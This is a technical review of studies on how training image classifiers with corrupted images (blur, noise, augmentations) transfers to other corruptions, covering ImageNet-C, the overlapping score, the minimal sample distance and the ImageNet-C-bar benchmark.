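Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet's mostly sharp photographs. They trained it for three more passes through the ImageNet training set, with some of the images blurred.

They simulated three kinds of blur. A uniform disc imitates defocus, as in ImageNet-C. A straight line of pixels imitates an object moving at constant speed. To imitate camera shake, they smeared the image along a random curved path. They blurred each photograph with its shorter side at 384 pixels and then shrank that side to 256, so a disc with a radius of 8 pixels ends up with a radius of about 5.3, between severities 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C's defocus blur.

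The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. In every column except "none", the training set included both sharp images and images with the named blur.

| Tested on | None | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Defocus, radii 2 to 8 | Camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp images | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
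| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 73.2 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 88.5 |

Training on either defocus or camera shake improved accuracy on the other. Training on camera shake raised accuracy on radius-8 defocus by 21 points, about four fifths of the gain from training on that defocus itself. Training on defocus of several radii raised accuracy on camera shake by 12 points, about three fifths of the gain from training on camera shake itself.

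Gains from training on one strength of blur also carried over only partly to other strengths of the same blur. A network trained only on radius-4 defocus gained 6 points on radius 8, out of a possible 27. A network trained on radius 8 gained 4 points on radius 4, out of a possible 8. Training on mild blur therefore can't be relied on to prepare a network for severe blur.

Training on defocus blur slightly lowered accuracy on uniform motion blur, from 83.3% to about 81%, regardless of the radii used in training. With 50,000 test images, a two-point drop is too large to be chance. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that the two blurs change an image's statistics differently, because defocus removes fine detail in every direction and linear motion removes it in only one. Training on camera shake raised accuracy on the same motion blur to 88.5%, probably because shake paths run in many directions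 and some are nearly straight, so the network had already seen something close to linear motion.

Leaving sharp images out of the training mix lowered accuracy far more. A network fine-tuned only on radius-8 defocus blur reached 88.4% on that blur, but 16.1% on sharp images and 28.0% on horizontal motion blur.

Hendrycks and Dietterich cite only this paper's negative results. They say that fine-tuning on one type of blur is not enough to generalise to other blurs, and that fine-tuning on several can marginally lower performance. The drop on linear motion fits that description, but they leave out the large gains between defocus and camera shake. A reader who knows the experiment only from their ImageNet-C paper would expect no transfer between blurs.

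### Two kinds of noise that did not help each other

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues found far less transfer in their 2018 paper *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, and trained ResNet-50s from random starting weights. Random guessing among 16 classes is right 6.25% of the time.

They used nine kinds of training image, two of which were ordinary colour and greyscale. The others had reduced contrast, blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, phase noise (which randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up an image), rotation, uniform noise, or salt-and-pepper noise. Uniform noise adds a random value between two fixed limits to each pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. During training, the program picked the strength of each distortion at random from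 the levels used in testing. The published comparison uses an intermediate level of each distortion.

In the first experiment, each network trained on one kind of image for 100 passes through the data. Each did very well on its own distortion, better than the human observers. On other distortions, the networks did slightly better than one trained on ordinary colour images in a few cases and worse in others. On uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, every network that had not trained on that particular noise scored close to chance. Even networks trained on one of these two noises scored close to chance on the other, although the two look much alike to a person.

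Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on pairs of distortions, with uniform noise on half the images and one other distortion on the rest. These networks did better on their own distortions and on a few unseen ones. But they had trained for 200 passes through the data, and a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved when it trained for 200 passes instead of 100. Geirhos and colleagues therefore think the longer training may explain most of the gain.

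In the last experiment, one network trained on every kind of image except those with uniform noise, and another on every kind except those with salt-and-pepper noise. Each reached high accuracy on the eight kinds it trained on. On the noise left out, accuracy stayed at about 11 to 14%, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. Training on the eight other kinds, including the most similar noise, gave at most an eighth of the improvement over guessing that training on the left-out noise gave.

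The distortions in this study were unusually harsh, but Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) also found little transfer with ordinary ImageNet-C corruptions. In an appendix to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a study of 204 classifiers, they trained ResNet-50s on one or a few corruption types for 120 epochs, choosing a corruption and severity at random for each training image. They concluded that robustness sometimes transferred but that, overall, the networks were robust only to the corruptions they had trained on.

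JPEG compression may explain part of the gap between corruptions in their results. Taori and colleagues tested most corruptions in two versions, one generated in memory and one read from the published ImageNet-C files, which are lightly JPEG-compressed. They found that the compression can noticeably change a network's accuracy. A network trained on noise generated in memory may therefore do worse on the published files, which add compression to the same noise.

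### The overlapping score

Phrases such as "does not transfer well" are hard to compare between studies. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed a numerical score for each pair of corruptions.

They start with a robustness score. For a network $m$ and a corruption $c$,

$$R_c^m = \frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $A_c$ is the network's accuracy on images with the corruption and $A_{\text{clean}}$ its accuracy on the same images without it. A network with a score of 1 loses nothing to the corruption.

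Take two corruptions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and three networks of the same design. Network $m_1$ trains with $c_1$, network $m_2$ trains with $c_2$, and a standard network (std) trains only on clean images. The benefit that training on $c_1$ brings against $c_2$ is $R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}$. Its size depends partly on how much the standard network had to gain, so Laugros and colleagues divide it by the benefit of training on $c_2$ itself, $R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}$. The ratio is the share of the achievable improvement that carried over. They compute the same ratio in the opposite direction, average the two, and replace a negative average with zero:

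$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same corruption, $m_1$ and $m_2$ have the same scores, so both ratios and the overlapping score equal 1. If training on each corruption does not improve robustness to the other, both ratios are 0.

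The following numbers are invented.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Noise | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Trained with noise | 80 | 72 | 44 |
| Trained with low contrast | 80 | 52 | 72 |

Dividing by the clean accuracy of 80 gives the standard network a robustness score of 0.50 on both corruptions. On low contrast, noise training raises the score to 0.55 and low-contrast training raises it to 0.90, so the first ratio is $0.05/0.40 = 0.125$. On noise, low-contrast training raises the score to 0.65 and noise training raises it to 0.90, so the second ratio is $0.15/0.40 = 0.375$. The overlapping score is the average of the two ratios, 0.25.

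Because the overlapping score averages the two ratios, it can hide a difference between directions. Suppose noise training had lowered accuracy on low contrast to 28% and contrast training had raised accuracy on noise to 68%. The ratios would be −0.375 and 0.875, but the overlapping score would still be 0.25. The score is also unstable for corruptions that barely reduce a standard network's accuracy. If training on brightness changes raises the robustness score on them by only 0.04, a chance difference of 0.01 in the gain from training on another corruption shifts the ratio by 0.25. The ratio can exceed 1 if training on one corruption helps with a second more than training on the second does.

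Laugros and colleagues define the overlap between two corruptions as a correlation between a network's robustness to one and its robustness to the other. Their formula, however, compares networks trained on different corruptions, so it measures how far the robustness gained by training on one corruption carries over to the other.

The formula can also be applied to older experiments. In the results of Vasiljevic and colleagues, the network trained on defocus of several radii and the network trained on camera shake have an overlapping score of about 0.71 when the defocus test uses radius 8, based on ratios of 0.60 for camera shake and 0.82 for defocus. The ratios use top-5 accuracies from fine-tuned networks, so the score is only roughly comparable with those that Laugros and colleagues computed for networks trained from scratch.

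### Which ImageNet-C corruptions overlap

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet and two network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. In each training batch for a corruption, half the images were corrupted and half were clean. One standard network and 15 networks each trained on one corruption are enough to score all 105 pairs. The computation took two weeks on a single GPU.

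The three noises overlapped strongly with one another. The corruptions that damage texture (the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped significantly, while the remaining types had much less in common. Laugros and colleagues link this to earlier work on the fine detail each corruption destroys. The two network designs gave very similar results, which Laugros and colleagues take as a sign that the score does not depend on the network. But both designs are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image, and both were trained from scratch, so their agreement is weaker evidence about transformers or networks already trained on large image collections.

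The strong overlap among noises seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues, who found almost no transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. The two studies did not use identical noises, but impulse noise in ImageNet-C is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, which means similar pairs of noises gave opposite results.

The overlaps also affect how to read an mCE, because progress on one overlapping corruption tends to bring progress on the others, and a single improvement can therefore lower the average several times. The eight types that overlapped most with the rest of the benchmark were the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation. Laugros and colleagues tested this effect with four published methods for making ResNet-50 more robust, all of which had looked strong on the full benchmark. ResNet-50's average CE was 81 on the eight overlapping types, and the methods lowered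 it by 10 to 22 points. On the other seven types its average CE was 73, and the methods lowered it by 5 to 10 points. Laugros and colleagues also found two corruptions, a blank border and a blank square, that overlap with none of the 15.

Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, produced a similar matrix by fine-tuning a VGG-16 that had been trained on ImageNet. They used 19 corruption types, the 15 in ImageNet-C and the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for tuning. They fine-tuned a separate network on each type at severity 5, using TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. Then they tested each network on all the other types. Training on one corruption tended to improve accuracy on similar ones but could lower it on corruptions from other groups.

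They also compared the networks' weights directly, without using test results. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ be the starting weights, $\theta_{\text{std}}$ the weights after training on clean images, and $\theta_c$ the weights after training on corruption $c$. Training on the corruption changed the weights by $v_c = \theta_c - \theta_{\text{init}}$, and clean training changed them by $v_{\text{base}} = \theta_{\text{std}} - \theta_{\text{init}}$. Part of $v_c$ only reflects learning the new dataset, so they subtract the component of $v_c$ that points in the direction of $v_{\text{base}}$:

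$$\mathrm{RWS}_c = v_c - P_{v_{\text{base}}}(v_c).$$

The remainder, called a robust weight signature, is the change due to the corruption itself. Similar corruptions had signatures that pointed in similar directions, roughly matching the noise, blur, weather and digital groups of ImageNet-C. In VGG-16, the first five layers accounted for more than 65% of the total size of the changes. These layers process small patches of the image, the scale at which noise and blur damage it.

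Cai and colleagues agree with Laugros and colleagues that training on one corruption helps with similar ones, but the two teams disagree about noise and blur. Laugros and colleagues place both in one overlapping group, while Cai and colleagues describe separate groups that can work against each other. Cai and colleagues trained only at the highest severity, which may increase the differences between corruptions.

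### Why well-tuned noise training helps more widely

The most encouraging result comes from Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half the images in each batch, choosing the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ from nine values based on the noise strengths in ImageNet-C. This alone beat almost every earlier defence tested with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Speckle noise also worked. The strength of the noise mattered a great deal, and a single fixed $\sigma$ did better than a mixture of strengths.

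They then replaced Gaussian noise with noise produced by a small second network, the generator. They alternated between training the generator to produce the noise that most degrades the classifier's performance and training the classifier to withstand it. This method, Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), worked better than plain Gaussian noise. In one version the noise at each pixel is independent, and in another it can be correlated between neighbouring pixels within 3-by-3 squares. The correlated version also improved accuracy on simulated snow, which the learned noise resembles. That fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that training on shifted, overlaid images helped with motion blur.

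Laugros and colleagues included this correlated version of ANT among the four methods they checked. It lowered ResNet-50's average CE from 81 to 60 on the eight overlapping corruption types and from 73 to 68 on the other seven. The other seven contain no noise, so the 5-point gain there is transfer to dissimilar corruptions. That gain is only about 7% of the starting error, compared with 26% in the overlapping group. Part of the 26% is simply robustness to noise, because the overlapping group includes the three noise types, which are close to what the network trained on. Rusak and colleagues report that their results on the non-noise corruptions lead to the same conclusion as their overall results.

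Four studies that reached different conclusions also differ in how they trained their networks.

| Study | Network at the start | Corrupted images in training | Strength | Transfer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Random weights | All, for networks with one distortion | Up to very strong | Almost none between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise |
| Taori and colleagues | Full training run of 120 passes | Random type and severity for each image | ImageNet-C severities | Little, with exceptions |
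| Laugros and colleagues | Random weights | Half | ImageNet-C corruptions | Strong among noises and within a wider texture group |
| Rusak and colleagues | Already trained on ImageNet | Half | Tuned | To many unseen corruptions |

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used vastly stronger noise than their own study did, and a rough calculation supports them. Geirhos and colleagues turned each image to greyscale, cut its contrast to 30%, and then added uniform noise, with limits of 0.35 in the published test. If the noise ranged from −0.35 to 0.35, its standard deviation was $0.35/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.20$. Ignoring clipping, this is equivalent to a standard deviation of about $0.20/0.30 \approx 0.67$ on a full-contrast image, compared with 0.38 for ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise. Since the published test used an intermediate noise level, some of the training images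 were noisier still. A network that learns to find objects in such images may rely on features peculiar to that noise.

Rusak and colleagues used a network that could already recognise objects in sharp photographs, and they kept half of every batch clean. They compare this with Ford and colleagues (2019), who trained a different network, InceptionV3, from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image and saw only a small improvement on corrupted images. The VGG-16 that trained only on radius-8 defocus, with no clean images, collapsed. Laugros and colleagues also trained from scratch but still found strong overlap, so pretraining can't be necessary for transfer between similar corruptions. Half of each of their batches was clean, which makes a lack of clean images a likelier explanation for the failures than a lack of pretraining. This remains a guess, because none of these four studies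 varied the share of clean images while holding everything else fixed.

Geirhos and colleagues judged transfer by accuracy on single distortions at an intermediate level, where a network not trained on distortions was already near chance on noise. Rusak and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which averages results over five severities, starting with mild ones. A modest improvement in robustness can show up at severity 1 or 2 but not on an image that is already almost unreadable. The choice of corruptions also favours noise training, since eight of the 15 ImageNet-C types belong to the group with the highest overlap. Because Rusak and colleagues took their range of noise strengths from the benchmark, its three noise types are not held-out corruptions for their method.

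A developer who wants broad robustness should therefore try adding moderate noise to some of the training images, tune its strength on corruptions that will not appear in the final test, and measure the gain on each corruption separately.

### A pretrained transformer in 2026

The networks in these studies were convolutional. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, repeated part of the test with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that had been trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes and then on the standard 1,000. Despite the title, they trained on ordinary corruptions and used no adversarial examples.

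They fine-tuned six copies of the network, each on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at severity 1, 2 or 4. The noise followed ImageNet-C, and for blur the severity number was the standard deviation of the blur in pixels. They then tested on 1,000 new images. Fine-tuning on blur raised top-1 accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3% for training severities 1, 2 and 4. Fine-tuning on noise also raised accuracy on noisy images, with larger gains from stronger noise.

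Networks trained on blur showed little or no change in accuracy on severity-4 noise, and the same was true of networks trained on noise and tested on severity-4 blur. Accuracy on clean images also barely changed. The VGG-16 trained only on blurred images fell to 16.1% on sharp ones, so the transformer retained its earlier learning much better, perhaps because its fine-tuning was gentler and used fewer images.

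The test is too small to rule out weak transfer. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 65%, chance moves a score by about 1.5 points. The blur-trained network gained about 10 points on its own corruption, so if a fifth of that gain transferred, the 2-point change would be hard to tell from chance. But the result is evidence against strong transfer between noise and blur, a question on which Laugros and colleagues and Cai and colleagues disagree. It doesn't directly contradict Rusak and colleagues, because they tuned the strength of their noise, kept half of each batch clean and tested on a wider range of corruptions. Gao and colleagues used one corruption per family and left transfer within a family, such as from Gaussian to shot noise, to future work.

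### Training on many corruptions at once

Since transfer between groups is unreliable, a developer can include every expected corruption in the training data. For related blurs, this lowers performance only slightly. In the experiment by Vasiljevic and colleagues, a network trained on sharp images and four radii of defocus lost 0.3 points on sharp images. On radius-8 defocus, it scored within 1.5 points of a network trained only on that blur.

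The loss of accuracy is larger when one network is trained on many kinds of corruption. Cai and colleagues trained a single VGG-16 on all 19 types for TinyImageNet. Its average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 23.6% to 43.6%, but its clean accuracy fell from 61.3% to 52.1%. Separate networks, each trained and tested on one corruption, averaged 51.6%. ResNet-50 was more accurate throughout, but the gap was still 8 points, with 48.0% on corrupted images for the single network and 56.0% for the separate ones.

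Using specialists would require storing 20 networks and knowing which corruption is present in each image. Cai and colleagues suggest that environmental sensors or a corruption classifier could supply that information. They expect a wrong choice to do only mild harm, since a network trained on one corruption also helps with similar ones, but they did not test this. Judging by their results, the harm could be larger when the classifier confuses corruptions from different groups.

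## Tests on corruptions kept out of method development

Laugros and colleagues point out that the developers of three well-known training methods, AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment, all used ImageNet-C to measure robustness. A lower error on the benchmark can therefore mean that a network handles degraded images better in general, or only that its training images resembled the benchmark's 15 corruption types. Testing on held-out corruptions, which were used neither to train the network nor to develop the method, can distinguish the two. Mintun and colleagues built such a set in 2021, and the seven training methods they tested on it kept between an eighth and two thirds of the improvement they had shown on ImageNet-C.

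### How the methods alter training images

AugMix uses nine image operations. Five are geometric, such as shifting the picture sideways, and four change its colours, such as solarizing, which inverts the brightest pixels. For each training photograph, AugMix applies a random sequence of operations to each of several copies and overlays the results. The full method also penalises the network for giving different answers to altered versions of the same photograph.

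Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise inside a square patch and leaves the rest of the photograph clean. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) write in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that confining the noise to a patch prevents a loss of clean accuracy. ANT, from Rusak and colleagues, trains on noise that a second network has learned to make as harmful as possible. DeepAugment passes a photograph through a network that reproduces images and disturbs the network's internal values, which produces a visibly altered version of the same scene.

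The comparisons include two other methods. AutoAugment applies geometric and colour changes that a search program selected for accuracy on clean images. Stylized-ImageNet repaints each photograph in the style of another picture, so the network can't identify the object by its texture and has to rely on shape.

### Measuring how close an augmentation comes to a corruption

Developers usually remove exact copies of the test corruptions from their augmentations. Mintun and colleagues argue that near copies matter just as much, such as overlaid shifted images that resemble motion blur. They wanted to measure how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. Comparing pixels would not work, because two programs can damage an image in the same way without producing the same value at any pixel.

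They therefore compared transforms by their effect on a trained network. They trained a WideResNet-40-2, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with only the standard augmentation. Its last hidden layer turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$. For a transform $t$, which may be an augmentation or a corruption, they computed the average shift that $t$ causes over a fixed sample of images $D_S$:

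$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_S}\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right].$$

The straight-line distance between $f(t_1)$ and $f(t_2)$ then measures how differently two transforms act on the network.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transforms, and so does a corruption, since each image gets its own random noise or blur. Each is therefore a cloud of points, but the distance between the centres of the two clouds is a poor measure of their similarity when the scheme mixes transforms. Suppose impulse noise sits at 0 on a line, motion blur sits at 10, and a scheme applies each to half of the training images. The scheme's centre is at 5, far from both corruptions, although it contains both exactly. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the distance between the centres of the mixture and impulse noise grew steadily, but error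 on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network apparently needs only occasional examples of a corruption to learn to handle it.

Their minimal sample distance (MSD) therefore looks only at the closest augmentation:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A} \sim p_a} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \right\|.$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation scheme, $p_c$ is the corruption at one severity, and $\mathbb{A}$ is a set of 100,000 transforms drawn from the scheme. The expectation averages over 100 random draws of the corruption, and each $f$ averages over 100 images. In the example above, the MSD to each corruption is close to zero.

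To test whether the MSD predicts errors, they trained a network with each of the $2^9 = 512$ subsets of AugMix's nine base operations and measured its error on the 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption type, they compared the networks' errors with the MSDs of their augmentation schemes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the schemes by distance and by error gives the same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 types, and reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. It was lower for pixelation (0.35), JPEG (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Distances computed with a different network, VGG-19, gave a similar pattern.

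This kind of correlation could arise because some schemes use more operations than others. Since the MSD is a minimum, it tends to be lower for schemes with more operations, and those schemes may also improve robustness for reasons unrelated to resemblance. Two further results make it unlikely that the number of operations explains everything. Including solarization brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise, since both put bright pixels into the image, but hardly changed its distance to motion blur. Including sideways shifts brought a scheme much closer to motion blur but hardly changed its distance to impulse noise.

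The second result comes from an experiment that varied similarity and held the number of transforms fixed. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix transforms, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets. A random subset of about 1,000 matched ordinary AugMix training, which would have drawn about 5 million. Training on the 100 or so closest transforms did better, but only by about one percentage point. Training on the most distant transforms did about five points worse. Mixing unrelated augmentations with useful ones therefore does little harm compared with leaving the useful ones out.

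By this measure, Patch Gaussian is also similar to glass blur, despite their names. Glass blur moves pixels around at random, so it affects the network more like noise than like blur.

### Choosing ten dissimilar corruptions of matched difficulty

If resemblance to the test explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike any in ImageNet-C. A fair comparison needs a second set about as hard as the first, because a larger error on the new set could otherwise mean only that its images are harder.

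Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, adapting image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths that still left the picture readable to a person. They assembled candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions with five severities each, and kept only those on which an ordinary network's average error came within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. They sampled 100,000 candidates and computed the distance of each from ImageNet-C:

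$$D = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c \in N}\,\min_{b \in B}\,\| g(c) - g(b) \|,$$

where $N$ is the candidate set and $B$ is ImageNet-C, with each corruption at each severity counting as a separate member, and $g(c)$ is the centre of the cloud of points for $c$. Comparing centres suits this step because both sides are single corruptions and neither is a mixture. The minimum ensures that a new corruption counts as distant only if it is far from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C. They then ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to the distance and kept the top ten.

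ImageNet-C-bar contains blue-noise, brown-noise, Perlin-noise and plasma-noise patterns, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, concentric waves, a single-frequency wave pattern, two kinds of sparkle, and the distortion of light by rippling water. The CIFAR-10 version shares some of these and adds others, such as lines and colour fringing. Mintun and colleagues selected the corruptions using only a network with standard augmentation, and fixed the selection procedure before looking at results for any of the methods under test. Some of the patterns are unlikely to come from any camera, so the set is better for testing how well a method generalises than for imitating field conditions.

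### Gains over the baseline on both sets

The matching made the two benchmarks about equally hard for a ResNet-50 with standard augmentation, which had an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. The table gives plain error rates, not mCE, which divides by AlexNet's error. Gains are reductions in error from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, C-bar | Share of gain kept |
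|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

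Every method helped on both sets, but less on the new one. On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied, and AutoAugment was last, 5.7 points behind Patch Gaussian. On the new set, AugMix was 4.2 points better than Patch Gaussian, and AutoAugment also overtook Patch Gaussian. Someone choosing between these networks by their ImageNet-C scores would have had no reason to prefer AugMix to Patch Gaussian.

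Mintun and colleagues report the change in error between the two sets, which is 7.3 points worse on the new set for both Patch Gaussian and the DeepAugment–AugMix combination. However, the combination keeps a gain of 9.4 points over the baseline, while Patch Gaussian keeps 1.1. They also conclude that broad schemes (AutoAugment, AugMix, Stylized-ImageNet and DeepAugment) generalise better than narrow ones. The table supports this for AugMix and DeepAugment, but Stylized-ImageNet kept a smaller share of its gain than ANT, which trains only on noise. The figures for ANT and both versions of DeepAugment come from single networks published by the methods' developers and trained with different settings, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little.

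The gains on the new set also come from only a few of its corruptions. One of them, the blue-noise sample, scatters dark pixels over the image much as impulse noise scatters bright ones, and Mintun and colleagues suggest that their measure may have wrongly placed it far from ImageNet-C. ANT cut the error on that corruption from 68.6% to 35.8%, which accounts for 86% of its gain across the ten types. Without it, ANT's average gain falls from 3.8 points to 0.6 and Patch Gaussian's from 1.1 to 0.3. About half of AugMix's gain comes from the same corruption. On the harder of the two sparkle corruptions, where the baseline error was 76.7%, no method got below 74.3%. The combined DeepAugment and AugMix network cut the error by 31 points on the single-frequency pattern and by 2.4 on that sparkle corruption.

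The results for CIFAR-10 are similar. AugMix gained 15.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11.1 on the dissimilar set, while Patch Gaussian gained 10.0 and 3.3. Despite its average gain, Patch Gaussian raised the error on colour fringing from 42.9% to 59.5%.

### Robust networks that do not depend on augmentation

The new corruptions might be harder in a way that did not show up in the baseline network's results. Mintun and colleagues checked for this with five published networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, such as their design or the amount of training data.

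| Network | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, weakly supervised | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| Noisy Student (EfficientNet-B0) | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| Vision transformer, small | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Three of the five networks did better on ImageNet-C-bar, one did about the same, and one was about a point worse. The networks differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show what made them robust. The results make it unlikely that ImageNet-C-bar is simply a harder test, and suggest that robustness from a better design or more data depends less on the choice of corruptions.

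### Later results on small images

More recently, Siedel and colleagues tested other methods on both the ImageNet-C corruption types and the dissimilar ones. They trained a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and on TinyImageNet. The table shows gains in accuracy over a network without the extra augmentation. Their own method adds computer-generated training images, restyles some images to look like paintings, and uses TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen simple operation to each image.

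| Training method | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 14.9 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 16.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Random Erasing | 0.7 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Random Erasing with noise | 14.3 | 9.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Mixup with CutMix | 4.9 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Their method | 23.0 | 15.0 | 24.6 | 13.7 |

When tested on dissimilar corruptions, AugMix kept almost four fifths of its gain on CIFAR-100 but only a quarter on TinyImageNet, so the share a method keeps can vary by dataset. Noise training again helped much less on dissimilar corruptions. On CIFAR-100, adding patches of noise to Random Erasing gained another 13.6 points on the ImageNet-C types but only 3.6 on the dissimilar ones, even though Siedel and colleagues had excluded every noise type found in either test set.

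Some methods did better on the dissimilar corruptions. Random Erasing blanks out part of each training image, and Mixup and CutMix combine two images and their labels. On ImageNet-C's corruption types these methods help little or only modestly, but on CIFAR-100-C-bar Mixup with CutMix almost equals AugMix. The likely reason is again that the augmentations resemble the test corruptions. The dissimilar set for CIFAR includes a checkerboard and lines that cover parts of the picture, and ImageNet-C has nothing similar. A developer who selected methods by ImageNet-C alone would have discarded them. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three training runs for each method, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

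### A blank border and a blank square

The blank border and blank square that Laugros and colleagues found to have no overlap with ImageNet-C belong to a larger group of corruptions they wrote, which also includes simulated rain, image shear and coarser pixel values. The border corruption paints a band 10 to 45 pixels wide around the edge of the image in a single random shade of grey. The obstruction corruption paints a randomly placed square, 50 to 120 pixels on a side, also in a single random shade of grey. The square covers between 5% and 29% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

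They tested both on the standard ResNet-50 and on the four robust versions they had already compared on ImageNet-C. The scores are CEs, so lower is better.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four robust networks did worse than the standard one on both corruptions. The fourth, AugMix, was 3 points better than the standard network on the border and matched it on the obstruction. DeepAugment had the lowest errors of all the networks on ImageNet-C but the highest on both new corruptions. Dissimilar corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar mostly reduced the robust networks' gains, whereas these two turned most of them into losses.

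Laugros and colleagues kept these two corruptions because nothing in ImageNet-C overlapped with them, so the losses are close to a worst case rather than typical of new corruptions. The paper gives no explanation for why robust networks did worse. Training against texture damage may make a network rely more on an object's overall shape, which a large square can cut in two. That would fit the result for Stylized-ImageNet, which is designed to encourage reliance on shape, but Laugros and colleagues did not test this.

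### Why the four extra ImageNet-C types are a weak held-out set

Some researchers use the four corruption types reserved for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate) as the unseen test instead. Mintun and colleagues say these four are perceptually similar to the 15 main types and would not be expected to work well as one side of a split.

In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) train a small teacher network on all 15 ImageNet-C corruption types, then train a student network on clean images from a different dataset while pushing its internal responses to be organised like the teacher's. They test the student on clean images and on the four extra corruption types, which they describe as held-out. With teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and students on CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose by 4.5 points, about a third of the gain from training the student directly on corrupted images.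 The student never saw a corrupted image, so some robustness did pass from the teacher. But the teacher had trained on three types of noise and four types of blur, and two of the four test types are another noise and another blur. The result shows that a student can inherit robustness to familiar kinds of corruption, but it is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

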